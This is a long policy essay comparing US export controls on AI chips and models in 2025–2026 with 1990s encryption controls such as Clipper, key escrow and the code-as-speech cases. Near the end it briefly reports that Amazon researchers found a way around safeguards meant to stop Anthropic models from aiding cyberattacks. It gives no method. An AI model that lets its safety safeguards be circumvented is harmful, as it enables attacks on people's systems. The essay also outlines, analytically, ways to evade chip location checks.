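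The law firm Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as a combined speed score of 12,000,000, or about 760 H100s. INF Tech's rented chips would have scored roughly seven times that. BIS adds together "linked data centres", which share work over a network, to stop operators from splitting a large customer between sites. Morrison Foerster advises companies to consider separating the compute that serves Chinese customers. Some operators will probably build unlinked sites just under the limit, as Nvidia built chips just under earlier limits.

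The rule also requires exporters to get a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer is headquartered in the United States and the exporter files reports. It gives chip factories abroad, such as TSMC's in Taiwan, fewer ways to show that a chip they make for a Chinese designer is harmless. It still lets companies supply compute for commercial recommender systems, which choose what shoppers and social media users see.

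That exemption resembles the earlier one for banking products, but it is harder to police because a data centre can switch the same chips from running recommendations to training a model within a day, whereas a banking product could do little except protect payments.

BIS issued the rule as "interim final", so it took effect on 19 November, before the public could comment. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the rule in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). But Morrison Foerster thinks some of the rule's claims about the legality of past rental deals are open to challenge.

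The rule also depends on an export taking place, so a Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia may fall outside it. The Carnegie Endowment had already found that BIS has limited tools for data centres in the United States. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, would give the agency clear authority over rented compute. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* supports the bill but says the Senate version defines cloud services too narrowly.

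### The Senate hearing and the defence bill

On 3 December Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, testified to the Senate Banking Committee. "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," he told the chairman, Tim Scott (Mollman and Feldman, *Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026). He said Nvidia had complied with the export rules. His prepared statement, previewed in CBS News' *Read Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's opening statement to the Senate Banking Committee*, denied that the company had knowingly sold to anyone who diverted chips to China.

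Senators pressed him on how many chips had gone to Megaspeed. McGuire, who wants tighter controls, calls the answers evasive and thinks the hearing's main task was to establish that number. McGuire also points out that the rules do not stop companies from selling AI chips to Chinese firms inside the United States, a gap unrelated to Singapore.

Both parties were hostile in the *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026). Scott, a Republican, said of the route to China, "that door must be slammed shut". Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat, asked why the government had let Nvidia's sales happen. The committee authorised a subpoena for Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, if he does not agree to appear on 17 December.

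Scott's support matters because three chip bills were on hold until he gave it. Congressional leaders plan to attach them to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century.

- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Officials could still license the H200 case by case.
- The MATCH Act would tighten controls on chipmaking equipment. It would stop exports to China of all immersion lithography machines from ASML, the Dutch company whose equipment prints the patterns on advanced chips.
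- The Chip Security Act would require a way to check whether exported chips had gone astray, possibly by location verification.

Lawmakers had moved to add the measures to the defence bill in July, when Beijing called them a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Scott endorsed them on the day of the hearing. According to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, the sponsors needed no further approvals after Scott's, and leaders could release the text within days. On 5 December McGuire expected all three to pass by the end of the year, but none was law yet. Tiahrt (2026), in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, argues that the bill should leave them out because they would harm the American chip industry.

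### Buying time or building a competitor

Supporters argue that the controls gain time while China is short of chips. Measuring output in units of Nvidia's B300 chip, Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, puts 2026 production at about 6.89 million on the American side and 62,000 to 160,000 at Huawei, China's leading AI chipmaker. He adds that executives at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have complained publicly about the shortage. The time could be especially valuable if AI systems can soon build their own successors without human help, a point Rhodium thinks may be near. Anthropic and many China hawks believe the country ahead at that point could gain a decisive lead.

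Huang doubts such a turning point will come. He argues that tighter controls push China towards making its own chips, and that selling it American chips would keep it dependent on them. Each side has money at stake, since Nvidia wants the sales and Anthropic competes with the Chinese developers who would use the chips.

Some independent analysts share part of Huang's worry. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* questioned in early 2025 whether the controls would hold back Chinese chip production. But Beijing was trying to replace foreign chips years before 2022, and it discouraged purchases of the H20 when Washington allowed them. It is therefore unlikely to let Chinese companies become dependent on American chips, even if Washington allows more sales.

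Rhodium's December study projects the effects of both policies to 2030. It compares the compute installed in the United States with all the compute Chinese firms can use, including what they rent. In the first scenario, Trump makes a deal that lets Chinese companies rent American compute through the large US cloud providers. In the second, the administration and Congress enforce the limits on rentals and smuggling and withdraw the H200 licences. Each scenario has two outcomes, depending on how well China expands its own chip production.

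| US compute as a multiple of China's | 2027 | 2030, weak Chinese production | 2030, strong Chinese production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deal on rented compute | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Strict enforcement | 12 | 17 | 5 |

Without strict enforcement, the 2027 multiple in the second scenario would be 6. Rhodium thinks Washington will most likely take a muddled course between the two policies, partly because Chinese retaliation could keep it from committing fully to either.

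These figures allow a rough test of Huang's argument. If he is entirely right, strict enforcement causes strong Chinese production and a deal leads to weak production, so the American lead in 2030 is about five to one under either policy. Strict enforcement still gives the larger lead in 2027, but China would end the decade with a chip industry it would otherwise lack, and the years after 2030 could favour the deal. If Chinese production will be weak under either policy, enforcement more than triples the 2030 lead. On these figures, the case for controls is strong for the next few years and much less certain after that.

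In *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, published in August 2026, Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues rated the United States and its partners dominant in chips and cloud computing but only level with China in AI models. The rating for models is generous to China, since the strongest public models are American, but after four years of controls China is much closer in models than in chips. Supporters of the controls can reply that smuggling and rentals kept the policy from being properly tested. That is plausible but hard to check without a count of the chips involved.

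### How chip limits compare with key-length limits

Export rules for both encryption and chips addressed worries about what foreigners might do by setting numerical limits, which companies could design products to stay within. Officials left the 40-bit encryption limit in place for years, whereas BIS has revised its chip rules repeatedly. Frequent revision keeps the limits relevant, but it makes the rules hard to follow and gives companies and foreign governments more chances to bargain.

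The chip limits have not weakened the products Americans use the way the 40-bit limit did. Nvidia sells full-speed chips in the United States and made the A800 and H20 as separate products for China. The limits have cost Nvidia revenue, but so far there has been no equivalent of FREAK or Logjam.

The largest difference is that chips, unlike encryption programs, can't be copied. Once one copy of a strong encryption program had left the country, anyone abroad could make more at almost no cost, so a control that stopped most copies could still fail completely. Making another chip takes a factory and equipment that very few companies can supply. Stopping most chip shipments therefore achieves most of what the control is for. The harm from diversion depends on how many chips reached China, which is why the senators wanted a number from Huang. Asking how many copies of an encryption program had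 reached a country would have made little sense.

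## Government access built into hardware, from the Clipper chip to AI chip location checks

In 1993, the Clinton administration tried to use the Clipper chip to give the FBI access to encrypted calls inside the United States, which export limits could not provide. The chip would protect calls much better than DES, and the government would keep a copy of every chip's key, an arrangement officials called key escrow. Froomkin considers the name a misnomer, because an ordinary escrow agent holds something for the parties to a deal, while the Clipper escrow agents would hold keys for investigators.

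The argument has resumed over AI chips. If the Chip Security Act passes, it may require exported chips to include location verification, and Nvidia has cited Clipper as a warning against building government controls into hardware. Whether that warning applies depends on what was wrong with Clipper.

### How a Clipper call worked

Clipper used Skipjack, a secret NSA-designed cipher with 80-bit keys. EFF's 1998 machine would have needed about 425,000 years to try every key. Because the public could not examine Skipjack, the government let five outside cryptographers inspect it. In 1993 they estimated that if the cost of computing halved every 18 months, an 80-bit search would take 36 years to become as cheap as a DES search was then, since each of the 24 extra bits doubles the work.

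The manufacturer gave every chip a serial number and a permanent "unit key". The government split a copy of each unit key into two parts, neither of which revealed anything about the key on its own. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency, kept one part, and an office in the Treasury kept the other.

When two people made a secure call, their telephones went through these steps:

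1. The chips agreed on a session key, a new key for that call only.
2. Each chip encrypted the session key with its own unit key.
3. It added its serial number and a 16-bit checksum, a short number that lets a receiver test whether data is genuine. It then encrypted the whole bundle with a "family key" that every Clipper chip shared. The result was the Law Enforcement Access Field.
4. The chips exchanged access fields, and each refused to continue unless the other's checksum was right.
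5. Skipjack encrypted the conversation with the session key.

An FBI agent with a wiretap order would record the call and use a device containing the family key to decrypt the access field, which held the serial number of the suspect's chip. The agent would send that number and proof of legal authority to the two agencies, and each would release its part of the unit key. The agent could then use the unit key to recover the session key, and use the session key to decrypt the conversation.

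The design had a drawback even if everyone followed the rules. Froomkin notes that once agents had a suspect's unit key, they could decrypt all of that person's later calls, whoever was on the other end. The chip's key could not be changed, so after the court order expired, only officials' procedures protected the suspect. The telephone's owner could not get a copy of the key.

### Why almost nobody bought it

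Congress had never given the executive branch power over private encryption, or even authority to set up an escrow system, so officials tried to create demand for Clipper. The government would buy many Clipper telephones, people who wanted to talk securely to officials would need the same equipment, and large orders would bring the price down. In February 1994 the administration made Clipper a federal standard, voluntary even for federal agencies. According to Froomkin, officials used its voluntary status to avoid answering objections that the plan was coercive.

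NIST received 320 comments on the proposed Clipper chip standard, and only two supported it. In a 1994 Time/CNN poll, about 80 per cent of Americans opposed the chip once pollsters had explained it. The FBI ordered about 9,000 AT&T telephones containing the chip to start the market, but few private buyers followed.

Even people who trusted the police had little reason to buy a Clipper phone, because a secure phone is useful only for calling people who have a compatible model, and hardly anyone did. Foreign customers would have been buying a phone that the US government could tap. Victims of a careless release of keys had no clear remedy, because the Attorney General's procedures stated that they created no rights for people whose calls the government intercepted.

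A related chip with the same escrow method did better than Clipper. The Fortezza card used it to encrypt email. The Defense Department, which could tell its own staff what to use, adopted the card for a messaging system with a projected two million users.

### What Blaze found

In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, tested a prototype of the card and examined how a chip decides whether to accept an access field. The receiving chip did not have the sender's unit key, so it could only test the checksum and could not verify that the encrypted session key in the field was real.

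A 16-bit checksum has 65,536 possible values, so an access field filled with random data had a one in 65,536 chance of passing. A sender's computer could generate random fields until one passed, which Blaze estimated would take about 42 minutes on average. Skipjack would then fully protect the communication, but an agent who opened the access field would find a meaningless serial number.

The NSA replied that people who wanted to avoid wiretaps would choose simpler methods, and 42 minutes was far too long to wait for a telephone call. But in saying so, the NSA conceded that evasion was easy. Blaze had found that a user could use the government's strong cipher and still keep the government out, which defeated the purpose of offering it, though he had not found a way to listen to anyone else's calls. The public learned this only because he had obtained the hardware, since the NSA had classified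 the method of making the access field.

### The case for escrow

Jarvis and Martin's *A Milestone in Encryption Control* quotes a classified 1992 FBI report warning that unregulated strong encryption "would establish an electronic sanctuary for conducting criminal activities". The FBI wanted honest users to have encryption that their adversaries could not break, and police to be able to decrypt conversations as they happened. Clipper appeared to provide both. Stewart Baker, then the NSA's general counsel, recalls Vice President Al Gore saying that every other option involved painful compromises and that escrow "elegantly addresses the issue".

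Dorothy Denning, a Georgetown University computer scientist and one of the five who inspected Skipjack, was Clipper's best-known academic supporter. She argued that wiretaps were rare but important in cases against organised crime, and that widespread encryption without escrow would end them. Clipper gave the police no new legal powers. Most people's calls were unencrypted, so a Clipper telephone would protect its owner from criminals and business rivals and leave the police with roughly the access they already had.

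That is a fair answer if Clipper is compared with an ordinary telephone, but a weaker one if it is compared with a telephone that has equally strong encryption and no escrow, which companies could already make. Philip Zimmermann, who wrote the free encryption program PGP, told senators in 1996 that voters might one day elect a bad government that had the technology to watch everything its opponents did. "It could very well be the last government we ever elect," he said. Requiring two agencies and a court order would offer little protection if that government controlled both the agencies and the courts.

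A more practical objection was that criminals would use something else. Supporters could reply that many criminals are careless and use whatever comes with the telephone, but that would help the police only if escrowed telephones were the usual kind, and they never came close to being so. The FBI understood this problem, and in a 1992 report it argued for prohibiting encryption that the police could not read. EPIC's *Efforts to Ban Encryption in the 1990s*, which presents documents the privacy group obtained under freedom of information law, describes the Bureau as convinced that Clipper-type encryption had to be compulsory, even while the administration was promoting a voluntary standard.

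Denning later moved away from her early position. In 1997 she and William Baugh studied criminal cases involving encryption and found that investigators usually got their evidence some other way. They expected the problem to grow, but the predicted disaster used to justify Clipper had not happened.

### From escrow to key recovery

The administration next tried to attach escrow to software. Under a 1995 plan, a company could export a product with keys of up to 64 bits if a private agent, instead of the government, held copies of the keys. The conditions were hard to meet, and Froomkin lists several. The company could not publish its source code, so outside experts could not check the program properly. The program had to stop working if anyone altered it, prevent users from encrypting a message twice, and block communication with unescrowed products. A company that held keys needed at least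 one employee with a SECRET clearance, so most businesses could not have acted as their own agents.

Officials were right that businesses need spare keys. If an employee encrypts the company's accounts and then leaves, the company has to be able to read them. Investigators wanted keys to both stored files and telephone calls, but the business need applies much more to files, since nobody needs the key to a past call unless they recorded it.

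A second plan appeared in May 1996. It would have required certification authorities, which vouch that a public key belongs to the person named on it, to collect a copy of the private key at the same time. Opponents called it "Clipper III" and said it would make escrow a condition of taking part in online commerce (MIT OpenCourseWare, *1995-97*, 2005). By that summer supporters had started using the term "key recovery", which meant much the same as escrow.

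In the autumn, the government offered to let companies export 56-bit DES immediately if they promised to build key recovery into their exports within two years. Products that already had key recovery could be exported with keys of any length. Eleven companies, including Apple, IBM and Hewlett-Packard, formed an alliance to develop the technology, and it grew to 60 members. Most wanted the export licences. They said they would supply key recovery if customers asked for it, but they continued to oppose any government requirement.

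In May 1997 eleven cryptographers and computer scientists published *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption*. They included Diffie, Blaze and Ronald Rivest, a co-inventor of the most widely used public-key cipher. They examined what it would take to give the police access, not whether the police should have it.

Investigators wanted keys at short notice, at any hour and without the user's knowledge. Key holders would need staff who could release secrets quickly to thousands of police agencies that they could not easily check. Fast, secret release would help a bribed employee or an impostor as much as an investigator. The collection of keys would also attract thieves, because one theft would open many people's messages.

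Stored keys also undo one of the best protections in modern encryption. Two devices can create a session key, use it and destroy it, so a thief who steals both devices the next day cannot read the conversation. Key recovery requires somebody to keep the means of reading it, so better programming cannot remove this weakness.

"The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption" advised against rapid, large-scale deployment of key recovery, but did not say that it could never work. The National Research Council had reached a similar view in 1996 and recommended that the government experiment with escrow on a small scale first. FBI director Louis Freeh was unpersuaded. He proposed controls on encryption inside the United States in September 1997, and told a Senate committee that encryption without recovery would "devastate our ability to fight crime and terrorism".

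### Apple's encrypted telephones and backups

The FBI renewed its demand for access after phones began encrypting their contents by default. In 2016 it got a court order telling Apple to write software that would help the FBI guess the passcode of an iPhone used by a gunman who had killed people in San Bernardino, California. The FBI wanted the tool for that one phone, but Apple refused, arguing that the same software would work on others. The FBI dropped the case after paying another company to unlock the phone.

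Britain demanded more in January 2025, when the Home Office secretly ordered Apple to provide access to encrypted backups, including those of customers outside the country. Only the customer held the key to these backups, so Apple would have had to redesign the feature to comply. In February it instead stopped offering the feature to new British users. Tulsi Gabbard, the US director of national intelligence, announced in August that Britain had agreed to drop the demand. In October the *Financial Times* reported that the Home Office had issued a second order in September, limited to British users' data.

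American officials spent the 1990s urging other governments to adopt key recovery, but in 2025 they sided with the company against an ally that was asking for something similar.

### How a chip can prove where it is

The AI proposal is meant to show how many restricted chips have reached China, a question senators put to Huang in December 2026. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the leading method, which measures how long a signal takes to travel.

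A trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends a message to the chip. The chip signs a reply with a private key stored inside it, which proves that this particular chip answered. The server checks the signature and measures the delay. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply that comes back after one millisecond must have come from within 150 kilometres. (Signals in optical fibre are about a third slower, so the true distance is normally shorter.)

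Suppose a buyer says its chips are in Malaysia, and a server in Singapore times their replies. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is almost 2,000 kilometres from the server, so a reply within 13 milliseconds cannot have come from there. A dishonest owner can delay a reply to make a chip seem farther away, but cannot make the signal faster. A quick reply therefore shows that the chip is not in China, but a slow one has to be investigated because it could mean smuggling or just a congested network.

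Satellite positioning would not work as well, because the signals are too weak inside data centres and easy to fake. The delay method is also cheap. Researchers at IAPS, a think tank that supports the bill, estimate that updating the chips' built-in software would cost perhaps less than a million dollars. They expect a worldwide system to need 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Transformer cites a *Financial Times* estimate that $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips secretly reached China in three months.

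Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, that location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is enough to tell Malaysia from China, but not to detect a move to a warehouse across town, where smugglers might relabel the chips before shipping them on. An owner could also disconnect a chip so that it stopped responding, and investigators would then know that it was missing but not where it was.

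A smuggler might try to copy the chip's private key, leave a computer in Malaysia to answer location checks with it, and ship the chip to China. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel consider this a real weakness, because the smuggler has the chip and plenty of time. They propose recognising each chip by small physical differences instead of a stored key. Their prototype re-identified chips with up to 100 per cent accuracy, but only in small tests.

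Even a perfect location check would not show who is using a chip. The chips INF Tech rented in Indonesia would have passed, because they were where their owner said they were.

### What the Chip Security Act requires

Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and a bipartisan group brought a matching bill to the House. People often call it a location-tracking bill, but the text leaves more room than that. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) allows four kinds of "chip security mechanism":

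- periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's site;
- periodic certification by an American-headquartered company that it still controls the chips;
- location checks through a landmark server, as described above;
- other methods that the commerce secretary chooses.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a later version of the bill in March 2026. wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act* records the vote as 42 to 0. A week earlier, prosecutors had indicted a co-founder of Super Micro, an American server maker, for allegedly diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers. According to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026), the indictment gave the bill new urgency.

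The March version of the bill gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a mechanism, while the original allowed 180 days. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, blames industry pressure for the delay. Rehman, who has no legal training, also points out that the bill calls for "periodic" inspections but does not require them to be a surprise. An owner who knows the date can borrow chips for the count or hide evidence beforehand. Depending on what the department chooses, the act could produce a worldwide system of signed location checks or just a yearly in-person inspection.

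Whether the act passes now depends on the defence bill, whose final text congressional leaders had not released as of 4 December 2026. Elizabeth Warren, who backs the act, wants every exported chip "tagged so we can tell what country it goes to", as Faisal reports. Senator Cotton's office is more modest, saying that "no tool is foolproof" but that past smuggling cases show a need for new methods.

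### Nvidia's answer to Washington and Beijing

China objected before Congress had passed anything. In July 2025, soon after the US government allowed H20 sales to resume, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia. CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips* reports that the regulator demanded documents about an alleged backdoor that could shut the chips down remotely. The regulator published no technical evidence. The Chinese government also wanted Chinese companies to buy fewer American chips, so it had a reason to raise doubts about them whether or not it believed the allegation.

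Days later, Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, replied publicly in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, writing that "NVIDIA GPUs do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors." He was answering two governments, because some American policymakers had proposed controls that could disable such chips remotely. He said that Clipper "represented everything wrong with built-in backdoors" and that researchers had found flaws that would let malicious people tamper with it.

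This history is only partly right. Blaze's best-known attack let users evade government access but did not let outsiders listen to their calls. The danger to users was that someone could have stolen the keys stored at the two agencies, though there is no public record that anyone did. Reber's claim that built-in access made customers distrust the product is better supported.

He also rejected comparisons between chip controls and the "find my phone" feature on a smartphone, saying that an optional feature under the user's control is not a hardware backdoor. Nvidia's own location software fitted that description at first. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* described it as opt-in when the company announced it in December 2025. The software measures network delay, as a landmark server would, and also reports data such as power use and temperature.

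On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said that the software, now named Fleet Intelligence, would no longer be optional for "neoclouds" outside the United States, the newer companies that rent out AI chips. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, quotes the company as saying it aimed to help with "the complex issue of possible smuggling and diversion". The announcement came two weeks after the remote-access rule and three days before Huang's Senate hearing. Nvidia gave no starting date. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the system covers more than 100,000 chips, a small share of those in use.

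The change also weakened the industry's technical objection. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the bill's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who co-sponsors the bill, later said that Nvidia's people had told him privately that of course they could do it. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Nvidia's people put nothing in writing and that the company did not respond to requests for comment. Foster has an interest in promoting his bill, but Nvidia's own product supports his account.

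### Does a location check create the same weakness?

A landmark server does not need any secret belonging to the chip's owner, whereas a Clipper agency held a secret that could open a person's calls. The server checks the chip's signature with a public key, which cannot decrypt anything, and the private key stays in the chip. Someone who broke into the server might learn which regions the chips were in, but could not read the data on them. The cryptographers' main objection of 1997 therefore does not apply to this kind of check. The Center for AI Safety, an advocacy group that supports the bill, is right on this point when it says that a location check is not a backdoor.

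Location data can still be sensitive, and software that reports more than location is more intrusive. The same group argues that a location check collects comparatively little, since companies already monitor the power use of their chips, and the pattern could reveal when a customer is training a model. A foreign customer could conclude instead that the government should collect only a signed reply and the delay in receiving it. The bill does not require Nvidia's fuller system, but Commerce officials may find it convenient to accept a tool that the largest supplier already has.

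Clipper and location checks share a weakness in that both rely on a secret inside a device to constrain the device's owner. Blaze needed only time and an ordinary computer to get around Clipper's checksum. Copying the key out of an AI chip should be much harder, and a smuggler would have to do it for every chip, but nobody has tested this protection against a government with billions of dollars' worth of chips at stake.

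Buyers of AI chips also have fewer alternatives than buyers of encryption had. In 1993 an American who disliked Clipper could use another encryption product, often for free, while a data-centre owner who dislikes location checks could turn to Huawei, whose chips are worse and in short supply. Transformer reports a worry that tracking will drive customers away from American technology, which is reasonable over ten years. For now, the shortage of good chips makes it much easier to attach a condition to their sale than it was to sell Clipper telephones.

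The comparison with Clipper is much stronger if an AI chip has to stop working when it fails a check, because a Clipper chip would not make a secure call without a valid access field. A remote shut-off would not expose the data of the AI chip's owner, but anyone who gained control of the system could shut down data centres. Reber notes that Nvidia's chips also run medical scanners and air-traffic systems, which makes his objection to a single point of failure persuasive in this case. The Chip Security Act does not require a shut-off, but its May 2025 version directed officials to study and develop further security mechanisms, according to AGORA's *Chip Security Act 2025* (2025). A shut-off is an obvious candidate once officials can see that a chip is in the wrong country but cannot recover it.

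## Controls on published code and on AI models

Location checks suit chips better than software because a chip can be in only one place. In June 1991 someone posted PGP, Philip Zimmermann's free encryption program, to Usenet, an internet discussion network with readers in many countries. Nobody had applied for an export licence. Federal prosecutors in California spent three years deciding whether to charge Zimmermann with exporting a munition. The offence carried up to 51 months in prison, as Arthur reported in the *Independent*.

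Zimmermann always said that he had not put the program on the internet himself, according to IEEE's *Case Closed on Zimmermann PGP Investigation* (1996). The prosecutors dropped the case in January 1996. Their announcement, which The Ethical Spectacle reprinted, gave no reasons, so the question of whether posting a program online counted as exporting it was left unresolved. Zimmermann's lawyer, Dubois, warned supporters in *Dubois' email followup to Zimmermann's reaction to the investigations end* that exporting cryptographic software was still illegal.

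Meanwhile, in 1995, MIT Press published *PGP Source Code and Internals*, which phreak.fm (2026) describes as several hundred pages containing the complete source code. Source code is the version of a program that people write and read. Another program, a compiler, turns it into object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs. A reader abroad could scan the pages, compile the result and have a working copy of PGP. Volunteers in Europe did this in 1997 with a later printed edition. The State Department had already decided that a different book of encryption code needed no licence, which made publishing PGP this way less risky.

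### Karn and the diskette

Philip Karn, an engineer, asked the State Department whether he could export Bruce Schneier's book *Applied Cryptography*. The department told him in March 1994 that he could export it freely. A week later he asked about a diskette containing the source code printed in Part Five of the book, and the department answered that the diskette was a munition. Karn lost two appeals inside the department and then sued.

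In *Karn v. US Dept. of State* (1996), Judge Charles Richey of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled against Karn. The arms export statute barred Richey from reviewing the Munitions List, so he considered only Karn's constitutional claims. He assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment protects source code. The NSA's stated reason for restricting the code was that the spread of encryption would help foreign intelligence targets hide information. Because this reason did not depend on disapproval of anyone's ideas, Richey applied a fairly lenient test, which the Supreme Court had used in 1968 to uphold a ban on burning draft cards. Under that test, the government must have an important interest and must not restrict speech more than that interest requires.

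Karn replied that the programs on his diskette were already available abroad, or were so weak that the NSA could break them. This was probably his best argument, but Richey refused to consider it, writing, "The Court will not scrutinize the President's foreign policy decision." Richey also thought it rational to treat the book and the diskette differently, since Karn conceded that using the printed code took more time and effort.

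The D.C. Circuit sent the case back in January 1997 because President Clinton had moved oversight of commercial encryption to the Commerce Department. The copy of its order in *Philip R. Karn, Jr. v. U.S. Department of State* (1997) carries a notice that lawyers may not cite it as precedent. Richey's opinion doesn't bind other judges either, but it shows how far a court may defer to the government on security.

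### Bernstein and the withdrawn opinion

Daniel Bernstein wrote a program called Snuffle as a doctoral student at Berkeley, partly to show that the export rules were absurd. The rules covered encryption but not one-way hash functions, which turn a message into a short fingerprint that nobody can reverse. Snuffle could turn a hash function into a cipher. Its source code filled fewer than four printed pages and left out the hash function, so it could not encrypt anything on its own.

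The State Department told Bernstein that he needed a licence to export his academic paper, the code and a set of instructions in English. He sued in 1995, and the department then said that its rules did not cover the paper. Judge Marilyn Hall Patel ruled in 1996 that source code is speech. She later struck down the State Department's rules, and then the Commerce Department's, as a prior restraint, which is a requirement to get official permission before speaking. American courts are more suspicious of prior restraints than of almost any other limit on speech.

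In May 1999, two of the three judges on the Ninth Circuit panel in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* agreed with her. They wrote that cryptographers use source code to express ideas, much as economists use graphs. The government argued that source code is different because it can control a computer. The majority answered that speech keeps its protection even when it also does something useful.

The rules failed because of how officials ran the licensing. Officials could refuse a licence whenever an export might conflict with "U.S. national security and foreign policy interests", a standard that gave applicants almost no guidance. They had 90 days to decide, but the deadline no longer applied if they referred an application to the President. No court could review a refusal.

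The majority stressed that its ruling was narrow. It did not hold that all software is expressive, and it took no position on object code. Judge Thomas Nelson dissented. He thought exporting encryption code was more like conduct than speech, because most people wanted the code in order to encrypt things. He would have let Bernstein challenge the rules only as they applied to his own academic work, not as a whole. Judge Myron Bright joined the majority but agreed that Nelson had a point, and suggested that the Supreme Court might want to take the case.

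This opinion has no force as precedent, though people often cite it as having established that code is speech. On 30 September 1999, the Ninth Circuit voted to rehear the appeal before a larger group of judges and withdrew the panel's opinion (*Daniel J. Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice*, 1999). The rehearing never took place. The government loosened its rules in January 2000, and the court sent the case back to Patel in April (Brausch, *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, 2016).

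Bernstein continued his lawsuit because he thought the new rules were still too burdensome. At a hearing in October 2002, a Justice Department lawyer told Patel that officials did not want researchers to email them every time they changed an algorithm. Patel relied on such assurances and dismissed the case in 2003 without deciding whether the new rules were constitutional. *Crypto Case on Indefinite Hold* (Bernstein, 2003) reports that she said he could return to court if the government concretely threatened to enforce the rules against him.

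### Junger and what is left of "code is speech"

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his course website to show students how computers work. Commerce officials told him in July 1997 that four of his five programs needed a licence. They let him export a printed textbook chapter containing encryption code, but said an electronic copy would need a licence if it included controlled software. A district judge upheld the rules, reasoning that encryption code is mainly functional.

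The Sixth Circuit reversed that decision in *Peter D. Junger v. William Daley* (2000). The judges held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas, and compared it to a musical score, which most people cannot read either. They also said that national security can outweigh this protection, but that the government would have to show that the harms it feared were "real, not merely conjectural", and that its rules would reduce them. The judges did not decide whether the encryption rules met this test. They sent the case back to the lower court because the rules had just changed.

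Junger remarked in LinuxSecurity's *The Bernstein cryptography case is dismissed* that his case, which began after Bernstein's, had become the leading one. The decision in Junger's case binds federal courts in Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee. In 2001 another appeals court, in New York, agreed that code is speech but still upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs.

Code is legally protected as speech in parts of the country, but the protection is limited. Under *Junger*, a judge has to examine the government's evidence of harm, which Judge Richey would not do in Karn's case. The government can still win if that evidence is good.

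### Model weights on the control list

The Diffusion Rule of January 2025 included the first American export control on any part of an AI model, though it drew little notice. Besides capping chip exports by country, the rule added entry 4E091 to the Commerce Department's control list, covering the weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A single A100 chip running at full speed would need about 10,000 years to perform that many.

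The entry did not cover published weights. A company would have needed a licence to send its weights to one customer in Brazil, but not to post them online for the whole world. This is as odd as the different treatment of Karn's book and his diskette. The exclusion still made some sense, because no licence requirement could recall weights that people had already downloaded, and a rule against publishing them would have invited another lawsuit like Bernstein.

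The entry had almost no practical effect because the Trump administration never enforced the Diffusion Rule. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that the entry covered only model weights. Officials took a new approach in June 2026 when they restricted access to whole models.

### Eighteen days in June 2026

President Trump had just chosen a voluntary approach. His executive order of 2 June told agencies to develop classified tests and a framework for evaluating frontier models up to 30 days before release. Rasser (2026) explains in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the order explicitly ruled out compulsory licensing.

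Ten days later, on the afternoon of Friday 12 June, the Commerce Department required Anthropic to get a licence before providing either of its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposed the requirement in an "is informed" letter. Researchers at Amazon, which is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with compute, had reportedly found a way around safeguards meant to stop the models from helping with cyberattacks. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had passed the finding to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

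Anthropic couldn't sort its customers by nationality at short notice, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone. The rule was aimed at foreigners, but it also left Americans without the models. Rules aimed at foreigners in the 1990s had similarly left many Americans with weaker encryption.

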